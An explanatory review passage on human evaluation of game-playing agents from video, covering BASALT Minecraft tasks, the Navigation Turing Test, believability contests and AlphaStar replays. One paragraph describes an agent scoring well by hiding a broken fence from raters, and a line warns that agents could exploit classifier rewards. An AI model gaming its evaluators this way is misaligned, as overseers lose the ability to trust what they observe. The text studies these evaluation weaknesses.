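| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
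| voggite | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

UniTeam's agent found caves better than the other programs did. It compared its current view with recordings of human players and copied what they had done in similar situations. It was still far behind both experts, and no learning agent beat the humans on any of the more specific questions.

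The 2021 winner, KAIROS, scored −0.23 on FindCave, about the same as that year's baseline at −0.26, and won because of its 2.81 on the waterfall task. These scores can't be compared with those from 2022, because a score depends on which other agents took part. KAIROS also ran its own study, described in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021). Seven people completed 268 comparisons, choosing which agent was best, fastest and most human-like. The videos ran at 20 frames per second to match the game.

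### Two attempts in the same world

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a *seed*. The 2022 organisers always paired videos from the same seed, so both players started in the same place, with the same hills and caves around them. Otherwise, a comparison might depend mostly on which player had the easier world. Among the human recordings, one player found a cave in under three seconds and another fell into a ravine and died in less than five, so they must have started very close to the cave and the ravine.

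Giving both agents the same world doesn't remove luck. If a cave lies just behind the starting point, an agent that happens to turn around finds it, while a better searcher that heads for the hills may not. A rater who watched only the second agent's first-person footage wouldn't know the cave existed.

The rater watches both videos, so if the right-hand player turns round and walks into a cave, the rater learns that the left-hand player has set off in the wrong direction. The rater now knows more about the world than either player did. This helps the rater judge who found a cave fastest, but it can distort their judgment of who went to likelier places, because the left-hand player may have had no reason to look behind it.

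This also complicates training a reward model on these comparisons. The rater may mark down the left-hand player because of something in the right-hand video, but a reward model usually scores one video at a time. The cave's location is then hidden context, like the key on the map.

Same-seed pairs can even rank two searchers in the wrong order. In the two-room example, raters who always chose the faster of two attempts in the same house would prefer the near-first agent only 40% of the time, although it is the better searcher. Watching whole episodes doesn't fix this here, because TrueSkill rates agents rather than individual recordings and doesn't account for how many minutes faster the winner was. If each agent's house were drawn independently, the near-first agent would win 52% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The effect was probably small in BASALT, where many agents struggled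 to recognise a cave. It would matter more between two competent searchers, and recording the time each takes to reach a cave would avoid it.

### The picture an agent takes itself

Part of the waterfall task is to take a photograph. MineRL, the software behind the competition, has no camera, so the agent moves to a good spot, faces the waterfall and ends the episode. In 2021 it threw a snowball instead. The last frame serves as the photograph, so the rater judges a view the agent chose.

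The last frame of a video can't show who made the waterfall. Minecraft's mountains have natural ones, and the 2021 baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom created any. Raters therefore had to say whether the player ended the video looking at a waterfall *it had built*, which they could tell only from earlier footage. The baseline had no memory, so it couldn't distinguish its own waterfall from a natural one.

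The GoUp agent made waterfalls about as often as people did, but raters thought its locations and pictures were worse. A yes-or-no question about whether a waterfall existed would not have revealed this difference. The first-person view is well suited to judging locations and pictures because raters don't have to guess what the agent meant to show.

### Pens and houses have a back

An animal pen is harder to judge from the agent's first-person view. Raters had to say whether it was fully enclosed, had a gate, stood next to a house, and held at least two animals of one type and no others. The task didn't require the agent to show any of this at the end, so it could close the gate, turn away and stop with the pen out of view. A gap in the far fence might never appear in the video, and a second sheep could be hidden behind the first. A rater who scrubs back may find a better view, but only if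 the agent looked at that part of the pen earlier.

Building the pen also involves finding animals, and raters compared how effectively the two players searched for them. The starting village in the evaluation always had suitable animals nearby. First-person footage shows the animals a player walked past, but not those out of view, such as a flock on the other side of a house. A rater may therefore not be able to tell whether a player who spends a minute looking for sheep was careless or started on the wrong side of the house.

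For the house-building task, the organisers required the agent to give a brief tour by turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof were visible. This resembles the robot hand waving its object at the camera, except that here the rater has asked for the demonstration and the agent loses no reward by giving it. But turning on the spot inside the house shows only the inner walls. Raters also judged whether the house matched the village's style, so a thorough tour would include a walk around the outside.

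Both building tasks forbade harm to the village, such as damaging houses, attacking villagers or taking animals from existing pens. Minecraft players have to face a block to break it, so raters could see an agent damaging a house unless they skipped that part of the video. Indirect harm is easier to miss. If an agent leaves a gate open and walks off, the animals escape out of view. Milani and colleagues expected even the random agent to score well on avoiding harm, since an agent that accomplishes little doesn't break much. An agent that rarely faces the village also has an advantage, because raters have few chances to see any harm it has done there.

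With an engine replay, a rater could fly around the pen or check for caves near the start, which the dataset's fixed videos don't allow. In the original proposal, Shah and colleagues wrote that competitors should aim for whatever raters would judge to be good, even if raters overlooked something important. By that standard, an agent that hides a broken fence by looking away has played well. Shah and colleagues said such oversights would matter in real applications.

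### Judging Minecraft agents since BASALT

Milani and colleagues hoped that their comparisons would help others build automatic judges to supplement people. A 2021 attempt by the team NotYourRL shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful judge. The team trained a reward model on automatic labels that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the higher-ranked clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its scores didn't visibly improve the agent. Ranking later clips higher is especially doubtful for FindCave, since an agent that is lost after two minutes may be further from a cave than when it started.

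Researchers still use the old videos. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares a new Minecraft agent with the BASALT methods, using the earlier agents' episodes from BEDD. This avoids rebuilding and rerunning the old agents, but the old footage still doesn't show what was behind the camera.

*MineExplorer* (2026) tests how well language models that can process images explore Minecraft. It computes scores with programmed rules and uses people to check them. Annotators watched a video of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting each task, with a diagram underneath showing which subtasks depend on which. They marked whether the agent had completed each milestone and rated its overall execution. They also checked whether the task was reasonable and whether the diagram left out any hidden prerequisites.

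Unlike the BASALT form, the diagram shows raters what to look for and in what order. It also makes a missing step easier to notice than when raters compare two videos and give one overall verdict. But raters can only mark a milestone as complete or incomplete. If an agent searches three promising hillsides and finds no cave, the milestone for finding one stays empty, and raters can credit the quality of the search only in the overall rating.

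## The Navigation Turing Test: judging from a camera behind the character

The main question in the Navigation Turing Test was how human-like a player seemed, which was one of several questions on the BASALT form. Raters watched two videos, each filmed from behind a character running through a game world, and picked the one that looked more human. The name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge should question a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. These results don't show which agent played better, because a human-like run isn't necessarily a good one.

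### Running to a known place

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) introduced the test in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, using a game from the studio Ninja Theory. They don't name the game, but it is probably Bleeding Edge, since players start on an island with three jump areas. The main map is about 500 by 320 metres. In each run, three blue containers marked a goal at one of 16 places, and people reached it in 26 seconds or less on average.

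Seven people who knew the map well recorded 140 runs. The researchers also trained two agents by trial and error. The agents earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and lost reward for falling off the map and for each step. They earned no reward for moving like a person.

The raters were 60 Microsoft employees in two groups of 30. Everyone in a group saw the same ten side-by-side pairs of videos, and both characters in a pair were heading for the same goal. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the two agents. Raters chose the video they thought was more likely to show a human player, explained why, and said how certain they were.

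The first group compared people with the *hybrid* agent, which received a coarse picture, and chose the person 84% of the time on average. The second group compared people with the *symbolic* agent, which received only numbers, and chose the person 77% of the time. Most raters chose correctly on each of the twelve human-agent pairs, so the majority judgment was more accurate than the average individual's.

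When raters compared the two agents directly, they judged the hybrid one more human, by 78% to 22% in the first group and 62% to 38% in the second. This is odd, because raters found it easier to tell human players from the hybrid agent than from the symbolic one. If each player had a single human-likeness score, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the other results would imply that raters pick the human player over the symbolic agent about 90% to 95% of the time, not 77%. The groups saw different videos, which may explain some of the gap. Devlin and colleagues also suspect that a rater's answers depend on which other videos they have seen. If so, a reward model fitted to such comparisons would depend partly on which agents the researchers chose to pair.

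### None of the players had to search

| | Picture | Information about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | The game screen | Marked on a mini-map throughout, on a map they knew |
| Symbolic agent | None, only the average depth of the scene | Exact angle and distance |
| Hybrid agent | A depth image of 32 by 32 pixels | Exact angle and distance |
| Raters | Video from behind the character | Where each run ended, if they hadn't worked it out sooner |

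The hybrid agent's depth image also came from a third-person camera, so the agent and the raters saw the world from roughly the same place. But the agent received 1,024 distances and no colour, so it couldn't see that the containers were blue. It didn't need to, because its other inputs gave their location.

The agent received an angle that pointed straight at the goal, even through walls, so if it turned in a circle, it wasn't looking for the goal, though a rater could easily think it was. An agent that followed this angle into a dead end and came out again would look much like someone exploring. The human players gathered information by glancing at the mini-map. The video doesn't show these glances, because players could make them without moving the camera.

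The test therefore gives some evidence of how people recognise human movement and choice of route, but very little of how they recognise a human searching for a goal. To test that, the players would have to start without knowing where the goal was.

### An agent that passed

*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with raters from Mechanical Turk and added a third agent. The researchers had noticed that the two older agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. They gave the new agent the same inputs as the hybrid agent but added a penalty for each of these faults. They also let it turn by six different angles to each side instead of three.

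Each rater judged six pairs, each made up of a person and one of the agents. The table shows the results of both studies, as means for 2021 and medians for 2023.

| Year | Agent compared with people | Raters | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hybrid | 30 | 84% |
| 2021 | Symbolic | 30 | 77% |
| 2023 | Hybrid | 50 | 83% |
| 2023 | Symbolic | 50 | 83% |
| 2023 | Reward-shaping (the new agent) | 92 | 50% |

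With six pairs, 83% means the typical rater got five right, and 50% means three, the score expected from guessing. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the median includes 50%. Both ends of the new agent's interval were 50%, so it passed, while the other two agents failed.

This criterion is fairly lenient. If every rater had a 55% chance of being right about each pair, about a quarter would get two or fewer right and 44% would get four or more, so the median would still be three out of six. The raters clearly found the new agent much harder to recognise than the old ones, but the median might not reveal a small remaining ability to recognise it.

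Raters' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale where 1 meant extremely certain and 5 extremely uncertain, the median was 2.17 for both the new agent and the symbolic one, although raters did no better than chance with the first and were usually right about the second. They were slightly more certain about the hybrid agent, at 1.92. Milani and colleagues suggest that video length may have contributed, because the symbolic agent's videos lasted 8.3 seconds on average and the hybrid agent's 15.3. Familiarity with the game or with similar games didn't predict accuracy either.

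The penalty for fast camera movements worked well for an agent that always knew the direction of its goal. The same penalty could harm an agent that has to find a key, because it would lose reward for looking round a room quickly. Training a searching agent on raters' preferences for smooth movement could cause the same problem, even without an explicit penalty.

### Known maps, trimmed endings and fixed cameras

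Milani and colleagues told raters to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map, which was true of the people in the videos. Without this instruction, a rater might expect a person to explore, and mistake a person's confident run through a side passage for a program's.

The instruction also changes how raters should interpret hesitation. Looking into a passage and turning back is sensible if the person has never seen the map, but more likely to be an agent's mistake if the person knows it. Researchers who study searches would need to tell raters whether the person knows the map.

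The researchers also edited the videos to hide the players' name tags and to start when the character landed on the main map. They cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos because people had to end their recordings by hand, which left their characters standing still for a moment. Raters might have learned to recognise people by this pause.

Cutting the final pause was reasonable, since it came from the recording method and not from navigation. But the same edit would be risky in a search task, because a player who stops near the end may be checking whether they have found the right object, and cutting every final pause would remove the evidence of this. In BASALT, one rater took standing still to mean that nobody was playing, whereas in the Navigation Turing Test it would have revealed that the player was human. How raters interpret a pause seems to depend heavily on what else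 they know about how the videos were made.

In the 2023 study, raters could pause, rewind and replay the videos but couldn't move the camera. Rewinding can lead raters to judge players with hindsight when the players are searching, but it does little harm here because these players always knew where the goal was.

The fixed camera mattered more because a wall or the character's body could hide an obstacle, and a rater then couldn't tell whether a sudden turn was a clumsy correction or a neat way round it. Devlin and colleagues had recorded the human runs with the game's replay engine before saving them as video files, so other viewpoints may have been possible at that stage. Milani and colleagues mention changing the camera and getting in the agent's way as ways for raters to investigate a player more actively in future. They couldn't give remote raters the studio's private version of the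 game.

### What raters said looked human

Between these two studies, *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) analysed hundreds of assessments of an agent that had passed the test. Milani and colleagues built on its categories when they sorted 395 of their raters' explanations from the comparisons with the hybrid and reward-shaping agents.

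Raters most often mentioned how smoothly the character or camera moved, how well the player responded to the surroundings, and how goal-directed the run seemed. They tended to describe the player they thought was human more favorably on all three counts. One rater praised a character for running in straight lines to where it needed to go, and said the other ran in circles and into objects.

Smoothness made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a player human and about 49% of the reasons for calling one non-human. The camera may have contributed to this, because when it follows the character, a sharp turn swings the whole picture. On a floor plan, the same turn is only a corner in a line. Raters who saw the paths from above might have talked more about detours.

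Accurate and less accurate raters mentioned smoothness about equally often but tended to interpret it in opposite ways. Those who judged at least five of six pairs correctly were more likely to take smooth movement as a sign of a person, while the others were more likely to take it as a sign of a program, apparently because they expected programs to move perfectly. More footage wouldn't necessarily correct this misreading, although examples of both kinds of player might.

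One rater chose wrongly, reasoning that a human would generally take the easiest route. The rater wrote that one video showed the more obvious route and the other "the longest possible one", which was the route the person had taken.

Routes are hard to compare from a camera behind the character. The videos share a goal, so the rater can compare how long the runs take, but a longer run isn't always a worse choice of route. The three jump areas lead to different parts of the map, and the videos begin only after the character has landed, so one player may have had farther to go. A path on a map would have shown this, but not why the player went that way.

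The researchers' guide for sorting raters' explanations lists "explore" as a sign of responding to the environment, and both "seeing through walls" and "already knows everything about the environment" as signs of not responding to it. Since raters generally associated responsiveness with people, knowing too much could make a player seem like a program. This fits poorly with the instruction to assume that the human knew the map. The mini-map also showed the human players where the goal was behind the walls.

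Looking around could count for or against a player, depending on whether the rater recognised a purpose in it. The guide lists a moving camera as a lack of smoothness, but the researchers give "deliberate camera movements" as an example of goal-directed behaviour.

Raters also interpreted the question differently. The 2023 survey asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world. Of the 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, two were clearly about real life, and 40 could have meant either. One rater doubted that a real person could jump from such a height without injury, while another thought a character had bumped into a wall because the player was distracted. Milani and colleagues recommend asking one question about real-world movement and another about how people play games, so that raters notice the difference.

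### Coordinates, video and a path from above

Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to do the raters' job. They tried six classifiers, which differed in how they represented a run:

- The *symbolic* classifiers received the character's coordinates in three dimensions. One looked at each position separately, and the other at short sequences.
- The *visual* classifiers received video frames of 320 by 200 pixels, also either separately or in sequence.
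- The *bar-code* classifier received a single picture of the whole video, made by averaging each frame into a line of colours and stacking the lines.
- The *top-down* classifier received a picture of the path from above.

The researchers trained the classifiers on 100 human runs and 198 agent runs, each labelled by its true source. They then tested the classifiers on the pairs that raters had seen, which showed new human players and newly saved versions of the agents.

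| Input | Chose the person over the agent | Agreed with most raters on which agent was more human |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, separate positions | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Coordinates, in sequence | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Video, in sequence | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Bar-code picture | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Video, separate frames | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Top-down path | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The middle column measures only how well these classifiers did on twelve pairs, and doesn't show that a view from above is the worst way to recognise a person. The researchers trained each classifier five times and tested it on the same pairs each time, so 0.85 means 51 correct choices out of 60, and 0.58 means 35. With so few different pairs, a couple of unusual runs could change these figures considerably.

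Coordinates also provided more training data. A single run supplies many positions but only one top-down picture, so the top-down classifier had fewer than 300 examples. It also started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which look nothing like a line on a map. The coordinates worked best, although Devlin and colleagues had expected the two compressed pictures, the bar-code and the top-down path, to work better than either video or coordinates. They had expected inputs close to what raters saw to help, but warned that video might suffer from too little training data. They think the visual classifiers probably overfitted, learning details of the training videos that didn't carry over to new ones.

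The simplest symbolic classifier gives the strongest reason to doubt that the view from above explains the gap between 0.85 and 0.58. It classified each position separately and then took a majority vote over the run. The path picture contained nearly all the information this classifier used, except height. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how well each classifier learned, and perhaps from height, which may matter on a map with several levels.

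This classifier also couldn't have detected smooth movement from a single position, so it must have learned that people and agents tend to pass through different places. That may work well on this map with these players, but the classifier could mistake a person for an agent if they took an unusual route.

Human raters have years of experience with how people walk and play, which none of these classifiers had. To find out which view is best for raters, researchers would have to show them the same runs as videos, paths and lists of coordinates. The coordinates would probably be the hardest for raters to use, although they were the best input for the classifiers.

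The last column shows that when both videos were of agents, no classifier agreed with the majority of raters much more often than chance. The classifiers had learned to separate these agents from these people without learning what makes one agent look more human than another. Devlin and colleagues recommend against using the classifiers directly as a reward for training, because an agent could learn to exploit their mistakes.

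### Should the judge play or watch?

In all these tests, the raters only watched. Researchers who study *believability*, meaning whether game characters seem human, have long disagreed about whether raters should take part in the game instead.

In this literature, *first-person assessment* means that the rater plays and *third-person assessment* means that the rater watches, regardless of where the camera is. Even and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, list both the rater's role and the camera view for earlier experiments. One of their examples of third-person assessment is a Quake II study in which people watched 20-second clips filmed in first-person view. The Navigation Turing Test is also a third-person assessment, and would still be one if its camera showed the view from the character's eyes.

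The best-known contest in which the raters also play is the BotPrize, held in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In its first two editions, each rater played ten-minute rounds against a person and a program, then rated how human each seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. A player needed a 5 from four of the five raters to pass.

In 2010, the organisers made judging part of the game by giving players a special weapon that labelled an opponent as human or program. A correct label killed the opponent, and a wrong one killed the player who had fired. This changed the behaviour being judged. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues report in *Assessing Believability* that some players concentrated on judging and others on winning, and that one person who played to exploit the new weapon was rated less human than every program.

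The organisers later removed the penalty for a wrong label and let players change their labels, counting only the final one. In 2014, they added raters on a crowdsourcing site who watched clips of the matches.

A rater who plays, unlike one who only watches, can hide, double back or block a doorway and see how the opponent reacts. That could be very useful for judging how the opponent searches. For example, the rater could leave a room by a second door, hide elsewhere, and see whether the opponent checks the room or walks straight to the new hiding place.

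But in such a game, the opponent is looking for the rater. A rater hiding behind a crate knows exactly where the search should end, and may see very little of it because the opponent is mostly out of sight. Togelius and colleagues point out that opponents in shooting games often appear for only a few seconds at a time, and that a rater who is busy playing has less attention for judging. They concede that a viewer doesn't experience the game as a player does, but expect viewers to judge more accurately. Watching also works for single-player games, which have no opponent to judge.

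### Mario in front of an audience

At the 2010 Asia Game Show, Togelius and colleagues showed sixty visitors videos of a person and five programs playing a short level of a Super Mario Bros. game. The visitors voted on who was in control.

| Player | "Human" | "Computer" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 22 | 32 | 6 |
| REALM, an evolved set of rules | 17 | 30 | 13 |
| Erek Speed's agent | 9 | 41 | 10 |
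| Robin Baumgarten's agent, which planned ahead | 6 | 46 | 8 |
| Agent that ran and jumped when necessary | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Agent that jumped constantly | 0 | 54 | 6 |

The human player received the most "human" votes, which Togelius and colleagues take as a sign that watching is a suitable method. But more visitors thought this player was a program than thought it was a human. The votes ranked the players in a plausible order, but they were not a reliable way to tell whether any one player was human.

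Raters in the Navigation Turing Test usually picked the person over the two older agents, but their task was easier than the Mario audience's. They had to decide which of two players was more human, while the Mario audience had to decide whether a single player was human. The Mario audience would also have voted "computer" more often if it expected mostly programs.

The person in the Mario video was a fairly skilled player who didn't explore. REALM moved in both directions, collected power-ups and began its jumps before reaching the edge of a gap, which may be why it came so close to the person in "human" votes. A more curious person might have done better, but the contest included only one human player.

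### Letting people play first

Even and colleagues looked for ways to let raters play without turning the game into a test. At first, they hid the study's purpose by asking about many aspects of the game instead of only the opponent. They later borrowed an idea from online games, where players can report someone they suspect of being a program. They assume that the more reports a program receives, the less believable it is. They call their results with this method extremely encouraging.

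Players can make such reports during ordinary play, which avoids the problem with the BotPrize weapon. But a report shows only that a player was suspicious. If an opponent walks straight to a hidden player, the report may not show whether the opponent cheated, heard footsteps or guessed correctly. Someone would still have to check a recording that included the opponent's inputs.

Another compromise is to play first and judge afterwards. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues had people play one-minute rounds of MAZING, a top-down maze shooter. The players then watched a replay and marked when their opponent seemed more or less human. The opponent moved at random while searching for the player and took the shortest path once the player was in sight.

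This separates playing from judging, but a player who watches the replay still remembers where they were hiding. They may see the opponent's random walk as a clever search if it happens to lead towards them, or a stupid one if it leads away. Comparing the players' marks with the opponent's field of view could show whether this happened.

Simple marks for "more" or "less" matched players' overall preferences better than a continuous scale did. One measure of how often an opponent had seemed believable correlated with players' choice between their two opponents at 0.74 when it was based on the simple marks, and at −0.11 when it was based on the continuous scale. Only 27 people remained in this analysis, so the difference is uncertain. In *Trace It Like You Believe It*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues trained models on such marks and on game records. The models based on simple marks predicted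 changes in believability correctly 72.5% of the time on average.

### Racing games and the camera

Cristiana Pacheco had earlier studied how a test's design affects its results. In *Studying Believability Assessment in Racing Games*, Pacheco, Tokarchuk and Perez-Liebana (2018) showed people recorded play from two racing games and varied how they asked about it, for example by using rankings instead of yes-or-no answers. According to a call for volunteers from Pérez Liébana, the games were Forza Motorsport 6 and Speed Dreams, and the online survey used short videos and took 8 to 12 minutes.

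The results changed with the design of the test. Both of the later MAZING papers list the camera, the length of the videos and the players' experience among the things that varied, and *Trace It Like You Believe It* adds the game's target audience.

These papers mention the camera only in a list, without saying how much of the change it caused. A different viewpoint might have made steering mistakes easier to notice, or just made one game look more realistic. Racing also involves little searching, because the track shows every driver where to go. In 2021, Even and colleagues wrote that a third-person view of the player being judged seemed promising but still needed testing. The Navigation Turing Test used such a view but did not compare it with another. Measuring the camera's effect would require showing the same runs from different viewpoints and changing nothing else.

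## AlphaStar in StarCraft II: full-map replays and the agent's own inputs

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Unlike the players in the Navigation Turing Test, who always knew where they were going, they spend much of the game finding out what their opponent is doing. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018, and people soon argued about whether the matches had been fair. They could watch replays that showed both armies at once, a view neither player had during the game, but the replays didn't show the inputs AlphaStar had received.

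### Fog of war, scouting and the camera

Two things limit what a StarCraft player sees. The fog of war hides enemy units unless the player's own units or buildings are close enough to see them. The screen also shows only part of the map in detail, so the player must keep moving the camera, using a small overview map as a guide. DeepMind and Blizzard's *StarCraft II* (2017), which presents the game as a challenge for AI research, lists both limits among the game's difficulties.

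Players scout to see into the fog, often by sending a cheap unit. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the agent's developers, describes positioning units and moving the camera as two ways of gathering information. Both compete with planning and fighting for the player's attention. In a replay, anyone watching the right part of the map can see a scout, but only someone following the player's own screen can see the camera move.

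### What a replay file can show

A StarCraft II replay stores the starting conditions and the players' actions, according to *What is in a Replay?*, the documentation for sc2reader, a program that reads these files. The game reconstructs the match from this data, so the viewer can change the speed and show either everything or only what one player's units could see. *Module sc2api*, a Docs.rs reference for software that controls the game, lists separate observer commands for moving the camera, following a player's camera and switching to a player's perspective. A viewer can therefore take a player's perspective, with that player's fog of war, and still look at parts of the map that the player never had on screen.

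Following the player's camera is misleading in replays of AlphaStar's first ten matches, because that version didn't use a camera. According to DeepMind's download page for the replays, reposted as *Replays of Nature paper version* (2019), the team added camera movements afterwards so that the target of each action would be on screen. In these replays, AlphaStar seems to look at a place, act there and move on. If an enemy unit came into sight somewhere else, a viewer might think AlphaStar had missed it, even though the unit was in its inputs.

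### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the agent beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. TLO played Protoss, one of the game's three sides, instead of his usual Zerg. DeepMind kept the matches secret until it presented them in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa beat a new version of the agent that had to move a camera.

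The version that won all ten games received a list of units and their properties. The fog of war applied to it, but it could read the details of every visible unit on the map without choosing where to look. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, compared this to zooming out as far as possible and stressed that it wasn't a "maphack", a cheat that reveals hidden parts of the map. One reader objected to the headline's combined score and suggested listing ten wins without a camera and one loss with one.

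Scientific American reported that other critics called the matches unfair. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, describes an informal survey with 20 usable replies. Respondents rated AlphaStar's peak speed and camera control as the two most important factors in its matches against MaNa. Korzekwa had recruited friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group, so the survey is better evidence of what interested onlookers believed than of why AlphaStar won.

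DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. It found that the agent switched between contexts about 30 times a minute, similar to the rate of the two professionals. DeepMind had also trained two new agents, one with a camera and one without, and the camera version was almost as strong on its internal leaderboard.

These arguments are weaker than they look. An agent can act in one place at a time and still use information from the whole map. The leaderboard measured play against other agents, which may not have tried the tactics a person would. MaNa's win doesn't settle the matter either, because it was a single game against a prototype that had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents he had lost to. Korzekwa suspected that both the camera and the shorter training contributed to the prototype's loss, partly because it seemed worse at handling events on opposite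 sides of the map.

### Checking speed in the replays

The replays gave clearer evidence about speed. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270. Over five-second periods, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute and MaNa at 615. AlphaStar looks slower on both measures.

Korzekwa then found that MaNa had reached his peak action rate early in the game, by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise commands that affected the result. In 15 replays of professional matches, players mostly peaked at around 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every win against MaNa.

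Korzekwa concluded that speed had given AlphaStar a substantial advantage, but warned that deciding which moments counted as combat was subjective. A full-map replay is suitable for comparing speed because a viewer can count each player's commands without knowing what either player knew.

### The camera in the Nature version

DeepMind changed the interface before testing AlphaStar in anonymous online matches later in 2019, and said the agent now had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under" (DeepMind, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*) gives the details.

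The new agent could move a camera that covered 32 by 20 game units. It still received some information about visible enemies outside the camera's view, but not their health or other details. It could also take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds.

| Player or viewer | Enemy units in the fog | Enemy units in sight but outside the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | Hidden | Rough positions on the overview map |
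| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Hidden | Full details, because it used no camera |
| Camera prototype, January 2019 | Hidden | No details |
| AlphaStar in the online matches | Hidden | Owner, position and display type |
| Replay viewer with both sides visible | Visible | Visible once the viewer moves the camera |

AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the new limits, wrote that the agent felt "very fair" and no longer caught everything when he attacked it in several ways at once. He is also an author of the paper, so his opinion is not independent. Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera lowered performance in a test against the game's built-in opponent, which suggests that the original free view had helped. The test used agents trained only by imitation, so it can't show how much the view mattered against MaNa.

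Even this version received data about the game rather than a picture of it. The data included facts that people have to infer or remember, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades, and units standing behind other units. A viewer who turns on AlphaStar's fog and follows its camera therefore still misses some of the information AlphaStar received.

A replay could also reveal that a player was AlphaStar. A Dutch player called Lowko noticed an opponent behaving strangely near the end of an online match. In the replay, he saw that the opponent had never used control groups, the shortcuts that people assign to sets of units. Other players published replays of suspected AlphaStar matches that showed the same thing. AlphaStar didn't need control groups because its interface let it select any set of its units directly.

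### The agent's inputs beside the opponent's view

In January 2019, DeepMind also published a visualisation of AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. It showed the agent's raw inputs, activity inside its network, some of its candidate actions, and its prediction of who would win. Alongside these was MaNa's view, which AlphaStar had no access to.

A viewer could use this display to check whether a unit on MaNa's screen was also in AlphaStar's inputs. The display also showed whether AlphaStar had been considering an attack while its units stood still, whereas ordinary footage shows only the action it took. The network activity is much harder to interpret, and a viewer can't tell from it what information AlphaStar retained about an army that had gone back into the fog.

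The win prediction can also mislead. AlphaStar learned using a *value function*, which predicts the result of the game. In the Nature version, the value function received both players' observations during training, but the part that chose actions never received the opponent's. DeepMind's January account mentions a "centralised value baseline", which suggests a similar arrangement, but doesn't explain what information the displayed prediction used. If it used both sides' information, it could fall when MaNa secretly built a stronger army, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that AlphaStar had noticed.

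The extra information was very useful in training. In one comparison, agents trained with it won 82% of their games on average, against 22% for agents trained without it. It didn't cause the problem of the rater who sees the key on a map, because the reward still came from winning or losing. In simplified form, training used

credit for an action = result of the game − result predicted before the action

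The prediction is the same whichever action the agent then chooses, so over many games it removes some of the effect of luck without favouring one action over another. An agent that attacks and loses to an army it couldn't have detected is penalised less if the value function had already predicted a loss.

### A scout that finds an empty base

Suppose AlphaStar sends a probe (the Protoss worker) to a place where the opponent may have built a second base. If there is a base, the opponent has probably spent less on its army, and AlphaStar should attack. If there isn't, it should defend. The two cases are equally likely, and sending the probe lowers AlphaStar's chance of winning by one percentage point because the probe isn't gathering resources. The chances below are invented for illustration.

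| Choice | Chance of winning if there is a base | Chance if there is no base | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without scouting | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Defend without scouting | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Scout, then attack or defend | 69% | 59% | 64% |

The probe finds empty ground, and AlphaStar defends. A viewer who could see both sides knew the place was empty before the probe set out. The trip looks like a waste to this viewer, and in this game it was, since AlphaStar would have defended anyway and kept the extra percentage point.

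When the replay shows only AlphaStar's vision, fog covers the location until the probe arrives, so the viewer can see why it was worth checking. Scouting raises the average chance of winning from 55% to 64% because the probe finds a base half the time, and AlphaStar can then switch to attacking.

The viewer still can't tell from this whether AlphaStar used what it learned. It had started by imitating human games, so it might send out a probe at that point just because people do. DeepMind's visualisation could help by showing whether AlphaStar had been considering an attack and dropped the idea when the probe arrived. If so, the information probably mattered.

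### An army that stays at home

A player who lacks information may also hold their army back. MaNa said after the matches that in the first five games he had seen many buildings that produce basic troops and little sign of advanced technology. He feared losing within the next minute, so he defended too heavily and neglected his economy. This may look timid to a viewer who can see AlphaStar's whole army, but a viewer who sees only what MaNa saw can more easily understand his caution, even though he later considered it a mistake.

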